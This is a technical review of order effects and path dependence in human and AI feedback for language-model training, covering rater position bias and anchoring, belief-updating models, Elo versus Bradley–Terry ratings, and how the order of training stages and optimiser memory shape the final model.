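# Order effects and path dependence in human and AI feedback

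## Where order enters the feedback process

Developers of language models first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with feedback from people or other models, in the form of scores, choices between answers, criticisms and rewrites. All of this happens in some order. A rater works through a queue of answers, a model rewrites a draft several times, and a company runs one kind of training after another. An order effect is a change in a judgment or result caused only by the order of the same items or steps. Path dependence is broader. A process is path dependent if its final state depends on the route to it, even when the last step or the total input is the same. Psychologists have long studied order effects in exam marking, sports judging and court decisions. Training AI models raises the further question of whether such effects stay in the individual judgments or reach the finished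 model.

### From one judgment to a trained model

In a typical feedback task, a crowd worker reads a user's question and two answers to it. Leading developers still use this kind of work. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms. The worker might rate each answer with a number on a fixed scale or write a critique, but more often the task is a pairwise comparison, which records only which of the two answers is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) counts all three as usable feedback and describes comparisons as the typical data for the next step, the reward model.

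A reward model is a network that assigns each answer a single number, its reward r. Developers fit it to many thousands of comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that answer y beats answer y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The formula has no term for which answer appeared on the left or what the worker had read a minute earlier, so any effect these had on the worker's choice ends up in the reward as if it reflected the answer's quality.

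In the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that RLHF relies on the assumption that people's preferences do not depend on how they are elicited, and that one annotation per pair is therefore enough. If that assumption is wrong, the problem is hard to detect from the data, because when one worker sees a pair once, in one order, there is no record of what they would have chosen in the other order.

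A language model, called an AI judge, can also take the worker's place. It may follow a constitution, a written list of principles for good behaviour. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model use such principles to pick the less harmful of two answers. They then trained a reward model on these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness.

Three other training methods come up often in this subject. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer against that of the rejected one, measuring both relative to a fixed reference model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one prompt from the current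 model and compares their rewards. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), developers of reasoning models typically run SFT, then sometimes DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

### The four places

Order can matter within one comparison because a person reads one answer before the other, and an AI judge receives both as a single string of text. The material being judged can also have its own order. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models short criminal cases with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order, and asked them to rate guilt. They distinguish the effect of evidence order from a preference for an answer option because of its position, since evidence order concerns how a judge combines information over time.

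Order can matter between successive judgments. A human rater remembers the last few answers. An AI judge could see each item in a separate prompt, but developers often put many items into one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied prompts with 25 items. When the judge writes its twelfth verdict, its input contains the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts already written. They distinguish an item's position in the prompt, which items surround it, and the order of those surrounding items. Only the first and third involve order. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) similarly has judges accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another in a shared prompt, across 200 shuffled orders.

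In a critique-revision loop, a model criticises an answer and rewrites it, once or repeatedly. Each revision starts from the previous draft, so a paragraph deleted in the first round can't be improved in the second. Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each round, so two drafts could be revised under the same principles in different orders. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a case where scores carry over too, with the judge receiving a score from an earlier round together with the current draft.

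Finally, order enters through the sequence of training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, assumes that this order matters and gives reasons for the usual one. SFT comes first because it is cheap and because reinforcement learning can't work until the model produces valid attempts to grade. DPO comes next so that the model learns preferences about taste and safety before reinforcement learning starts to trade them for a higher completion rate.

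*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how the order of training stages could matter. SFT uses fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers that the current model writes, so an earlier stage changes the data that a later stage works on. GRPO, for example, values each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model writes four answers, with reward 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer gets a value of about 1.73 when it is the only correct one and about 0.58 when three are correct. The same correct answer therefore has a much larger effect on a model that rarely finds it, and how often the model finds it depends on its earlier training. DPO also depends on earlier training through its reference model,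 which is normally the model as it stood when the stage began.

### A then B, B then A

Order effects in all four places can be tested by doing A then B, doing B then A, and comparing the results. Acikgoz and colleagues express this test in terms of training stages. If U_A(π) is the model that results from applying stage A to model π, order matters when U_B(U_A(π)) differs from U_A(U_B(π)). A and B could also be two answers on a screen, two items in a queue or two critiques of a draft.

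Reversing two training steps can be hard to interpret as a test of order effects, because it changes both the history and which step came last. If a model ends up more cautious when its caution training comes after its helpfulness training than when it comes before, the most recent training may simply have the most influence. To find out whether older history matters as well, a researcher has to keep the last step the same and vary what came before it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) takes this approach. It starts with models that behave alike on the standard tests after SFT but have different earlier training, gives them identical further training, and checks whether they diverge.

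*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses both designs. Every model starts with SFT. Some get no further training, and the others go on to DPO alone, GRPO alone, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. Comparing the last two sequences is the reversal test, while comparing GRPO alone with DPO-then-GRPO shows how adding DPO first changes the final model. A single sequence could not show either effect, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. SFT always comes first because it teaches the answer format the later stages need, so some pairs of stages cannot practically be reversed.

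"The same steps" is also a looser description in some settings than in others. Two essays stay the same whichever one comes first. When a stage of reinforcement learning moves, its procedure stays the same, including the prompts and the reward rule, but the answers it learns from change with the model. Similarly, a critic in a revision loop follows the same procedure but gets a different draft.

Researchers usually guard against order effects in judgments by counterbalancing, which means showing items in different orders equally often so that they can measure the effect of order or average it out. But the repeated comparisons can introduce order effects of their own. A judge that compares a pair as AB and later as BA has already seen the pair by the second comparison, and the service behind an AI model may have changed in the meantime. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) addresses this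 with a blocked design that balances the time of each call and the kind of call that preceded it. Before comparing verdicts, it also converts each "first" or "second" into the answer shown in that position.

### Position bias, carryover, anchoring and contrast

Take a rater who, with nothing else in view, would give a certain answer 6 out of 10.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. For example, a rater comparing two equally good answers might pick the one on the left, then switch to the other when their positions are swapped.

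Even when a rater scores one answer at a time, an earlier item, score or answer can influence the judgment. This influence is called carryover, and it can move a score towards the earlier value, which is anchoring, or away from it, which is a contrast effect. If the screen shows that a colleague gave an answer a 3, anchoring may pull the rater's score down to 5. If the rater sees no colleague's score but has just read a superb answer, the current one may look thin by comparison and also get a 5. Because the score is the same in both cases, a researcher can tell the two effects apart only by varying the earlier value and checking whether later scores move towards it or away from it. In research on exam marking, *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) calls the pull towards earlier items assimilation and distinguishes it from contrast.

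Some changes over a session don't come from any single earlier item. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a survey on the value of health gains, distinguishes learning, which makes later answers more accurate, from fatigue, which makes them more careless. Primacy and recency mean that the earliest or the latest item in a sequence has more influence, but these terms only describe the pattern and don't explain it. Making a judgment may also affect later judgments. Bessis and colleagues asked for an interim rating of guilt in half of their conditions to test whether giving one changes the final rating on the same evidence.

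### Noise, and order that carries information

A difference in judgments between two orders is weak evidence of an order effect unless we know how much judgments vary when the order stays the same. People can be inconsistent even when judging the same item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If the exchange had appeared at a different place in a queue each time, the variation could easily have been mistaken for an order effect.

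This variation, called run-to-run noise, is the difference between two repeated judgments, or two training runs, that were meant to be identical. Suppose an AI judge changes its verdict on 12 of 100 pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. If it also changes 10 of 100 when the order stays the same, the swap has added only two changes to those produced by chance. But chance should favour the first-placed and second-placed answers about equally, so if all twelve changes favoured the first, they would be hard to attribute to chance, even though the total is only slightly higher.

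Xie and Alanwar compare the effect of a new batch with the largest effect of any of four trivial changes: reshuffling the items, renaming their labels, rewording the instruction, and rerunning the same prompts one at a time. They include the rerun because the arithmetic of processing many prompts in parallel can alter a verdict even when the judge always outputs its most probable next word.

Training runs also need to be repeated for each order, which is far more expensive. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines things like which answers the model samples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with somewhat different results. With only one run per order, researchers can't distinguish an order effect from chance. Acikgoz and colleagues repeated one comparison from several saved points in the earlier training, but they caution that this does not replace variation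 across seeds. Saved points from a single run all share the effects of that run's seed.

Even a real order effect need not be a mistake. A rater told to reserve the top score for the best tenth of answers cannot know whether the first answer belongs there. After fifty answers, the rater has a fair idea of what the best tenth looks like. It would be sensible to give a middle score early on and a top score to an equally good answer later. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, show that scores that depend on position can be the best possible response for a rater who wants to report ranks accurately. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, instead explain that judges avoid extreme grades at the start because an A for the first student leaves no higher grade for a better one.

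The dataset is flawed under either explanation. A reward model given the two scores without their positions will treat two equally good answers as unequal, however reasonable the rater was. Similarly, a judge might be right to use an earlier reviewer's score, since it may hold real information, but the judge's score is then no longer an independent check. When two answers are shown in random order, position bias can't be justified this way, because an answer's position carries no information about its quality.

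### What each kind of study can answer

Researchers have approached order with several kinds of study, and each leaves a different gap.

| Kind of study | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | Under which assumptions must order matter, and how much? | Whether real raters and training runs fit the assumptions |
| Records of labelling projects and multi-round training | Do scores or models shift along the sequence in real work? | Whether order caused the shift |
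| Experiments that randomise the order human raters see | Does order alone change people's judgments? | Whether the change reaches a trained model |
| Reversal and carryover tests on judges | Does a verdict change when only the place of an answer, or what preceded it, changes? | Whether the change reaches a trained model |
| Experiments on revision loops | Does the final text depend on the sequence of critiques and rewrites? | Whether a model trained on those texts inherits the difference |
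| Training runs that differ only in order or history | Does the finished model depend on the route? | Whether the answer holds for other models, data and sizes |

Zhao and colleagues point out that most early experiments on essay raters used inexperienced people who made few judgments, while professionals in a large examination may work half automatically and behave differently. Records of real examinations include these professionals, but the order in such real-world records is often deliberate. Unkelbach and Memmert mention that gymnastics coaches send their best performer out last, so a rise in scores towards the end of a team's turn could be due to the judging or to the gymnasts' ability.

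## Mathematical models of order dependence

Whether order matters depends on the rule that combines the steps. Some rules give the same result in any order, and these provide a baseline for comparing the others.

### The Bayesian baseline

A Bayesian holds a probability for a claim and revises it as evidence arrives. If the probability is expressed as odds, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

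Suppose a rater thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, or odds of 1. The answer's citation checks out, which is three times as likely if the answer is correct. One step of its reasoning looks wrong, which is three times as likely if the answer is incorrect. If the rater checks the citation first, the rater's belief rises to 75% and then falls back to 50%. If the rater checks the reasoning first, it falls to 25% and then rises back to 50%. The final belief is the same because the odds are multiplied by 3 and by 1/3 in both cases, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) states the general result that conditioning on one piece of evidence and then another gives the same belief as conditioning on both together.

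This guarantee covers only the belief held once all the evidence is in. Halfway through, the two raters above believed 75% and 25%, so they would have had good reason to give different scores at that point. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) describes a Bayesian respondent who shows order effects when answering two questions because they already believe the questions are correlated, so dealing with one gives them information about the other.

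The guarantee also depends on the kind of information. According to *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008), the order of Bayesian updates makes no difference (they commute) because the result of one experiment does not revise the result of another or make it obsolete. When new information can make old information obsolete, there is no reason to expect both orders to produce the same belief.

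Jeffrey's rule, a method for learning from uncertain evidence, can produce order dependence. Someone using it sets a claim's probability to a new value and adjusts their other beliefs to fit. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance that an answer is correct at 70% and another puts it at 40%. A rater who adopts each figure in turn ends at whichever came last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the later evidence as overwriting the earlier, and notes that methods based on likelihoods give the same result in either order. If the rater started at 50% and treated the two opinions as likelihood ratios of 7 to 3 in favour and 3 to 2 against, the result would be about 61% whichever came first. An AI judge that receives an earlier score can adopt it as its own or weigh it as evidence, and only weighing it as evidence protects the judge from order effects.

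### Adjusting a belief step by step

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a different rule in 1992 to describe how people actually revise beliefs. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from the current belief and moves it by some fraction of the strength of the new evidence:

C_k = C_(k−1) + w_k (s_k − R)

Here C_k is the belief after the k-th item, s_k is the strength of that item, R is a reference point and w_k is a weight. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the version for judging a single claim, in which beliefs run from 0 to 1, strengths run from −1 to 1, and R is 0. The weight is the current belief for negative evidence and one minus the current belief for positive evidence. A strong belief therefore changes more in response to negative evidence than to equally strong positive evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information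 Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

If a belief starts at 0.5 and the evidence is one positive and one negative item, each of strength 0.5, the final belief depends on their order. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.75. The negative item then has a weight of 0.75, so it lowers the belief by 0.375 to 0.375. If the negative item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25, and the positive item, now with a weight of 0.75, raises it to 0.625. The first update matches the Bayesian example, at 75% or 25%. The second overshoots the starting point of 0.5 because each item has more effect when it contradicts what came before.

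In general, with a positive item of strength p and a negative item of strength n, the final belief is higher by p × n when the positive item comes last, whatever the starting belief. In this example, the difference is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two positive items produce no order effect, since each removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. The model therefore predicts recency for mixed evidence, stronger recency when the items are stronger, and none when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency with inconsistent evidence, and stronger recency when the items were further apart in subjective value. Training people to understand the task did not remove the effect.

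Hogarth and Einhorn's model also allows for primacy, because people may become less sensitive to evidence as a series goes on. Suppose the second item in the example has only half its normal effect. Then positive-first ends at about 0.56 and negative-first at about 0.44, so the first item has more influence. In this example, recency gives way to primacy when the second item keeps less than two-thirds of its normal effect. Primacy can also arise when someone gives only one judgment at the end of a short, simple series, because the model assumes they anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for the others. The same rater, with the same evidence, can therefore lean towards the latest item when scoring after every item and towards the first when scoring once at the end. This flexibility makes the model harder to refute, since a researcher can usually explain either pattern unless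 the response format and the length of the series were fixed in advance.

When the task is to estimate a quantity, the model replaces R with the current belief, so each new item moves the belief part of the way towards that item's value. If the weight is always 0.1, every later item reduces the influence of an earlier one by 10%, which produces a recency effect. If the weight is 1/k at the k-th item, the belief is the ordinary average of the items and their order has no effect. Rating systems and training algorithms use nearly the same rule, with a step size in place of the weight.

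A smaller change to Bayes' rule also produces recency. Bayesian updating adds each new piece of evidence to a running total, the logarithm of the odds. If a person keeps only part of that total before each addition, earlier evidence counts for less. With 80% retained, the two 3-to-1 items from the first example leave a belief of about 45% or 55%, depending on which came last. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* found this kind of pattern among people who watched a series of eight beads and estimated which box they came from. Their final estimates were higher when the supporting beads came late than when they came early in the mirror-image series.

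Averages can hide how many people depart from the Bayesian baseline. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave participants four signals about a hidden state and asked for a probability after each one. Only a quarter to a third of them showed order dependence, but when the one conflicting signal came last, their final probability estimates were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier. Most of them ended up favouring the state that the evidence as a whole counted against. The other participants showed no order effect in almost all cases.

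Sarnoff also tested an assumption shared by all the models so far, that the current belief contains everything from the past that matters for the next update. The assumption failed throughout the sample, so even people who showed no order effect were path dependent. People responded differently to the next signal when they had built up their belief over several signals than when the experimenter gave them the same belief as a starting point, and the sequential beliefs were up to 15 points more extreme.

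### A rater who does not know the range

A rater can also produce order effects while making no mistake about the evidence. Wang and Pananjady model someone who has to score n items one at a time, without changing earlier scores, on a scale that is relative to the whole set. At position t, the rater knows only the item's relative rank r, meaning its place from the bottom among the t items seen so far. The score is

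y = x(t, r) + noise

where x can be any function that, at a fixed position, gives a higher score to a higher relative rank. Nothing requires x to give the same item the same score at two different positions.

A special case shows why a careful rater's scores would change with position. Suppose n items arrive in random order and the rater wants each score to be as close as possible, in squared error, to the item's final rank, counting up from the worst. If the t-th item ranks r-th among those seen so far, the best score is its expected final rank, r(n + 1)/(t + 1). Dividing by n + 1 gives r/(t + 1), which lies between 0 and 1. The first item always gets 0.5 because there is nothing to compare it with. An item that beats everything before it gets 0.67 if it arrives second and 0.91 if it arrives tenth.

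These scores can put items in the wrong order. If four answers arrive as best, worst, second-worst and second-best, their relative ranks are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and their scores are 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60. The second-best answer scores highest, and the best ties with the second-worst. If the dataset records each answer's position, someone can still rebuild the ranking by placing each answer in turn: the second goes below the first, the third between them, and the fourth just under the first. Wang and Pananjady's correction is a version of this insertion procedure that allows for noise. They prove that no method can do better in general under their model, and on their crowdsourced ratings it often beat sorting by score.

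For AI feedback, this suggests that a labelling project should store each rating's place in the rater's session. The effect should be strongest early in a task, because r/(t + 1) approaches the item's true standing as t grows. Wang and Pananjady make the same point about people who work full time marking essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and already know the range of essays to expect. A labeller who has done thousands of ratings is in a similar position until the mix of answers changes, for instance because the developer switches to a better model.

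The model uses only ranks, so it leaves out anchoring and contrast, and a much better predecessor has the same effect as a slightly better one. In a real queue, raters may be learning the range while also being influenced by neighbouring items. Correcting for range learning would then leave the influence of neighbouring items in the scores.

### Combining comparisons into ratings

Order can also affect ratings after the judging, when comparisons are combined into one rating per competitor. Elo, a system from chess, updates ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − expected score) points, and the opponent loses the same number. The winner's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the winner's rating minus the opponent's before the game.

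Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, start with Elo ratings of 1000 and K = 32. Ann wins the first game and moves to 1016, while Ben drops to 984. Ben wins the second game. His expected score was only 0.454, so he gains about 17.5 points instead of 16. He ends at about 1001.5 and Ann at 998.5. Each has won one game, but Ben is about 3 points ahead because he won last.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two games gives a tie. The fitted lead d is the value that makes the full set of results most probable, and the probability of one win each, σ(d) × σ(−d), is highest at d = 0. Since the total probability is a product over games, the fit depends only on the number of wins, not their order.

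A three-point Elo gap is trivial in chess, but the gap grows when results come in runs. If Ann wins ten games in a row and Ben then wins ten, Elo puts Ben about 130 points ahead and gives him a 68% chance of winning the next game. Bradley–Terry still rates them equally. When two players are evenly matched, each new game between them with K = 32 removes about 9% of the influence of every earlier game, so seven more games remove roughly half of that influence. This discounting helps if players improve over time. It makes less sense for comparing answers or model versions whose quality does not change while the votes come in.

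Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula for the probability of a win. An Elo update is a single step of gradient ascent on the Bradley–Terry probability of the latest game, meaning that it moves the ratings a little in the direction that most improves the fit. The order effect comes entirely from stopping after one fixed-size step per game. Halving K, which sets the step size, to 16 cuts the two-game gap from 2.9 points to about 0.7, roughly a quarter of its original size, so the gap grows with the square of the step size.

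Reward models fall between the two methods. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which ignores order, but developers fit them with a limited number of gradient steps on batches of comparisons processed in sequence. So the formula doesn't guarantee that shuffling the comparisons would leave the reward model unchanged.

### Two gradient steps

The squared step size appears in model training for the same reason. Let θ be a model's weights, and let L_A and L_B be the training losses for stages A and B. The gradient g_A points in the direction in which L_A rises fastest, so one training step on A moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_A, where η is the step size. The Hessian H_A, the matrix of second derivatives of L_A, gives the change in g_A when the weights move a little.

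Start at θ₀ and take a step on A. The weights are now θ₀ − η g_A. The gradient of B at this new point is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − η H_B g_A, because the step on A has moved the weights. A step on B therefore leads to

θ_AB = θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

Exchanging the letters gives the other order:

θ_BA = θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same in both, so they cancel:

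θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The remaining error is of order η³. Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a commutator or Lie bracket. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) uses it to study the order of training data from different domains, including two languages in pre-training.

A model with a single weight x is small enough to check by hand. Suppose training on A moves x towards 1 and training on B moves it towards −1. The losses are (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, the gradients are x − 1 and x + 1, and both second derivatives are 1. From x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, a step on A moves x to 0.1. The gradient of B is then 1.1, so the step on B subtracts 0.11 and ends at −0.01. B then A ends at +0.01. The bracket is 1 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = −2, and multiplying by 0.1² gives −0.02, which is the exact difference between the two orders. As with Elo, the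 later update has slightly more effect, because the earlier one moves x further from the later one's target and so makes the later gradient larger.

The bracket is zero when A and B affect separate weights that do not interact, because a step on either one leaves the other's gradient unchanged. In a model with one weight, it is also zero if both losses are parabolas with their minimum at the same point, even if one is much steeper. The order can matter even when the gradients don't conflict, as it does when A and B have the same gradient at the start but different curvature.

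### Training each stage to convergence

Real training stages take many steps. If the one-weight model takes k steps on A and then k on B, it ends at −(1 − q)², where q = 0.9^k. This is −0.01 for one step per stage and −0.77 for twenty. If each stage runs until it converges, A then B ends at −1 and B then A ends at +1, so the final weight depends only on which objective came last. The gap between the two orders is then 2, compared with 0.02 for one step per stage.

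If the last stage is held fixed, by comparing A then B with B alone, the difference instead disappears at convergence. The results are −0.01 and −0.1 after one step per stage, −0.77 and −0.88 after twenty, and −1 for both at convergence. The reversal test, which compares A then B with B then A, therefore shows its largest effect when the first stage no longer affects the result.

Forgetting is complete here because B has a single best value of x. With two weights, x and y, suppose B's loss is (x + y − 1)²/2, which is zero at every point where x + y = 1. From (0, 0), training on B to convergence leads to (0.5, 0.5). If stage A has first moved the weights to (1, −1), the same training leads to (1.5, −0.5). Both models have zero loss on B, but the difference between x and y is 0 in one and 2 in the other. Further training on B cannot remove that difference because B's gradient always changes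 the two weights equally. Large language models have far more weights than a typical fine-tuning stage determines, so the effects of earlier stages can persist in the same way, though experiments are needed to measure how much they do.

Mixing the stages reduces the dependence on order. If the one-weight model is trained on A and B in alternating single steps indefinitely, its weight eventually moves back and forth between about −0.05 and +0.05, close to the compromise at 0. A small order effect remains because the weight depends on which step came last.

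### Why optimiser memory matters

The derivation above assumes that each step depends only on the current weights and data, but developers usually train language models with optimisers that also use past gradients. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that using past gradients changes how the order effect depends on the step size.

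Momentum is the simplest such memory. The optimiser keeps a running average m of gradients, replaces it at each step with βm + (1 − β)g, where g is the current gradient, and moves the model's parameters by −ηm. With β = 0.9, a gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average at the current step, 0.09 at the next, and so on. After K steps, the total weight of the gradient from step r is 1 − β^(K−r+1). Over 16 steps this is 0.81 for the first gradient and 0.10 for the last, because the first contributes to all 16 steps and the last to only one.

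In the plain two-step case, the terms in η cancelled because A and B had the same weight in both orders. With momentum they have different weights depending on their positions, so the cancellation fails and a difference proportional to η remains. The one-weight example shows the change. Starting with an empty memory, the final x for A-then-B minus the final x for B-then-A is:

| Step size | Without memory | With momentum, β = 0.9 |
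|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | +0.0178 |
| 0.01 | −0.0002 | +0.0018 |
| 0.001 | −0.000002 | +0.00018 |

Cutting the step size tenfold reduces the gap a hundredfold without memory but only tenfold with it. Memory also reverses the gap's sign, so the first objective has the larger effect. This is partly because training stops after two steps, when most of the second gradient's contribution is still in the memory. That contribution would reach the weights if training continued, but it is lost if the next stage begins with a fresh optimiser.

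AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, also keeps a running average of squared gradients, which it uses to scale the step for each weight. Sweeney replayed different orderings of the same data from one saved optimiser state, so that only the order varied, and measured how the variance of the results grew with the step size η. Variance scales with the square of the gap, so the exponent should be 2 if the gap is proportional to η and 4 if it is proportional to η². The measured exponents were 4.00 for plain gradient descent, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW, close to what the theory predicts. When Sweeney increased the number of steps the memory spanned in inverse proportion to the step size, the smaller, second-order effect came back.

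The effect can be large enough to spoil a comparison between two training recipes. Sweeney fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate (step size), the average difference in held-out loss between the mixtures was 0.0013, while the standard deviation across shuffles was 0.0042. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture gave the wrong ranking 44% of the time. By Sweeney's formula, a reliable comparison would take about 170 shuffles per mixture at this learning rate and about eight at the lowest. This is a hard case because the two mixtures were nearly equal in quality, but developers often face such choices.

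Optimiser memory resembles what Sarnoff found in people. Two training runs with identical weights can respond differently to the next batch because their optimisers have stored different information from earlier batches.

### Predicting the better order

The bracket can also be used to predict which order is better for a given target task. For a task E with gradient g_E, the loss on E after A-then-B minus the loss after B-then-A is, to second order, η² times the dot product of g_E with the bracket. In the one-weight example, take A itself as the target. Its gradient at 0 is −1 and the bracket is −2, so the predicted loss is 0.02 higher for A-then-B. The actual losses are 0.51005 for A-then-B and 0.49005 for B-then-A.

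Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested this on real models by predicting which order of training on two datasets would be better for a third, then training in both orders. The SFT test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and categories of instructions such as summarisation. After a single step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 471 of 480 cases (98.1%), whereas guessing would be right about half the time. For DPO, using sources of preference data from the UltraFeedback collection, it was right in 352 of 356 cases (98.9%).

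Accuracy fell as the stages grew longer. With 20 steps per dataset, the same predictions were right in 73.1% of cases for SFT and 72.2% for DPO. In a larger set of trials, in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to predict different kinds of text, accuracy was 93.0% at one step, 81.5% at 20 and 65.3% at 50. With AdamW, the formula's accuracy was only 57.1% at 20 steps, and an exploratory version that accounted for the optimiser's memory reached 59.6% at ten. These AdamW results are not far above chance, and they matter more in practice because AdamW is closer to what developers use.

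The method extends to more than two datasets. Three datasets can be ordered in six ways, and combining the pairwise predictions picked the best order in 175 of 200 trials. These figures measure how often the prediction picks the better order, though the difference between orders may be too small to matter. Sweeney also trained only parts of the final layer, about 1–2% of the weights, in most of the language-model tests. A version that trained parts of the last eight layers of the Llama model was right in 80.9% of cases.

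Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested both the formula's accuracy and its usefulness for forecasting. They measured the bracket in nine models with between 82 million and 7 billion parameters, each with a small trainable add-on called a LoRA adapter. When they calculated the bracket from the same batches used in training, it matched the measured gap in weights almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.002. In a harder, preregistered test, they estimated the bracket from one sample of data, trained in both orders on a second and measured the effect on a third. The bracket failed to predict the results of this test. The harder test is closer to the situation of a developer choosing an order ahead of time, who has to estimate the bracket from a sample and needs to predict the effect on new data.

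To measure how soon order starts to matter, they also looked for the step size at which the gap between the two orders reached about a tenth of the total distance the weights moved. That step size varied by a factor of about a thousand across models and pairs of tasks. For more than a third of the combinations, order mattered at step sizes where the effect of either update alone was still easy to predict. So even if each stage behaves predictably by itself, a developer can't infer that order is harmless.

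The order of training can also leave a detectable trace in a model's weights. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) studied pairs of models that took one training step on each of two datasets, in opposite orders. Comparing the difference in their weights with the bracket identified which model was trained in which order in 92% of cases across four language models. The trace weakened with further training.

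Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in these results, because the derivation treats A and B as fixed losses, but an earlier stage changes the data that reinforcement learning trains on. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney avoided this by freezing the sampled answers in a test modelled on GRPO, but the results did not carry over to answers other than those used to calculate the bracket. DPO uses a fixed dataset, but even its loss depends on the order of the stages if each stage uses its starting model as the reference. This adds a term of order η² that the bracket for a fixed reference does not contain. For stages that run for thousands of steps with sampled answers and AdamW, researchers still have to train the model in both orders and compare the results.

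## Records from labelling projects and multi-round training

Training a large model in both orders is expensive, but records of past work are cheap and plentiful. Crowdsourcing platforms keep labels in the order workers gave them, and developers have published accounts of training successive versions of a model. It is hard, though, to work out what caused a pattern in these records.

### Predicting each label from the one before

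Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carryover in labels that other researchers had already collected from crowd workers. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label and the correct answer:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁ Y_(t−1) + β₂ Gold_t + noise

Y_t is the worker's label for the t-th item and Gold_t is the expert label for the same item. If workers respond only to the current item, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that labels move towards the previous one, which suggests anchoring. With β₁ = 0.1 on a 100-point scale, a worker would score the same item 6 points higher after giving the previous item 80 than after giving it 20.

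A negative β₁ means that labels move away from the previous one. This could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a random sequence should keep alternating. A worker who has just answered "true" twice may feel that a "false" is due before reading the next item. Both explanations predict the same labels, so the regression can't separate them.

Mathur and colleagues applied the method to four tasks. The coefficients below are for the more accurate workers in each.

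| Task | Answer format | β₁ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Yes or no | −0.169 | Away from the previous label |
| Which of two events happened first? | One of two | −0.567 | Away from the previous label |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | Mostly 0 to 100 | −0.01 | No significant effect |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 0 to 100 | +0.030 | Towards the previous label |

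The coefficients for the two-answer tasks are changes in log odds, so they are not comparable with the other two. In the event task, if a worker had a 50% chance of giving an answer right after giving the other one, the chance of giving it right after giving the same one would be only about 36%. These results depend partly on leaving out careless workers. With everyone included, the effect in the sentence task was not significant, and the paper's table and text give the effect in the event task opposite signs. In the headline task, workers rated six other qualities between one rating of an emotion and the next, which may have weakened any carryover.

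Among good workers, the translation effect (β₁) fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still deciding how to use the scale at the start. Workers whose scores had failed the quality checks showed a much larger effect, 0.192, and no such decline.

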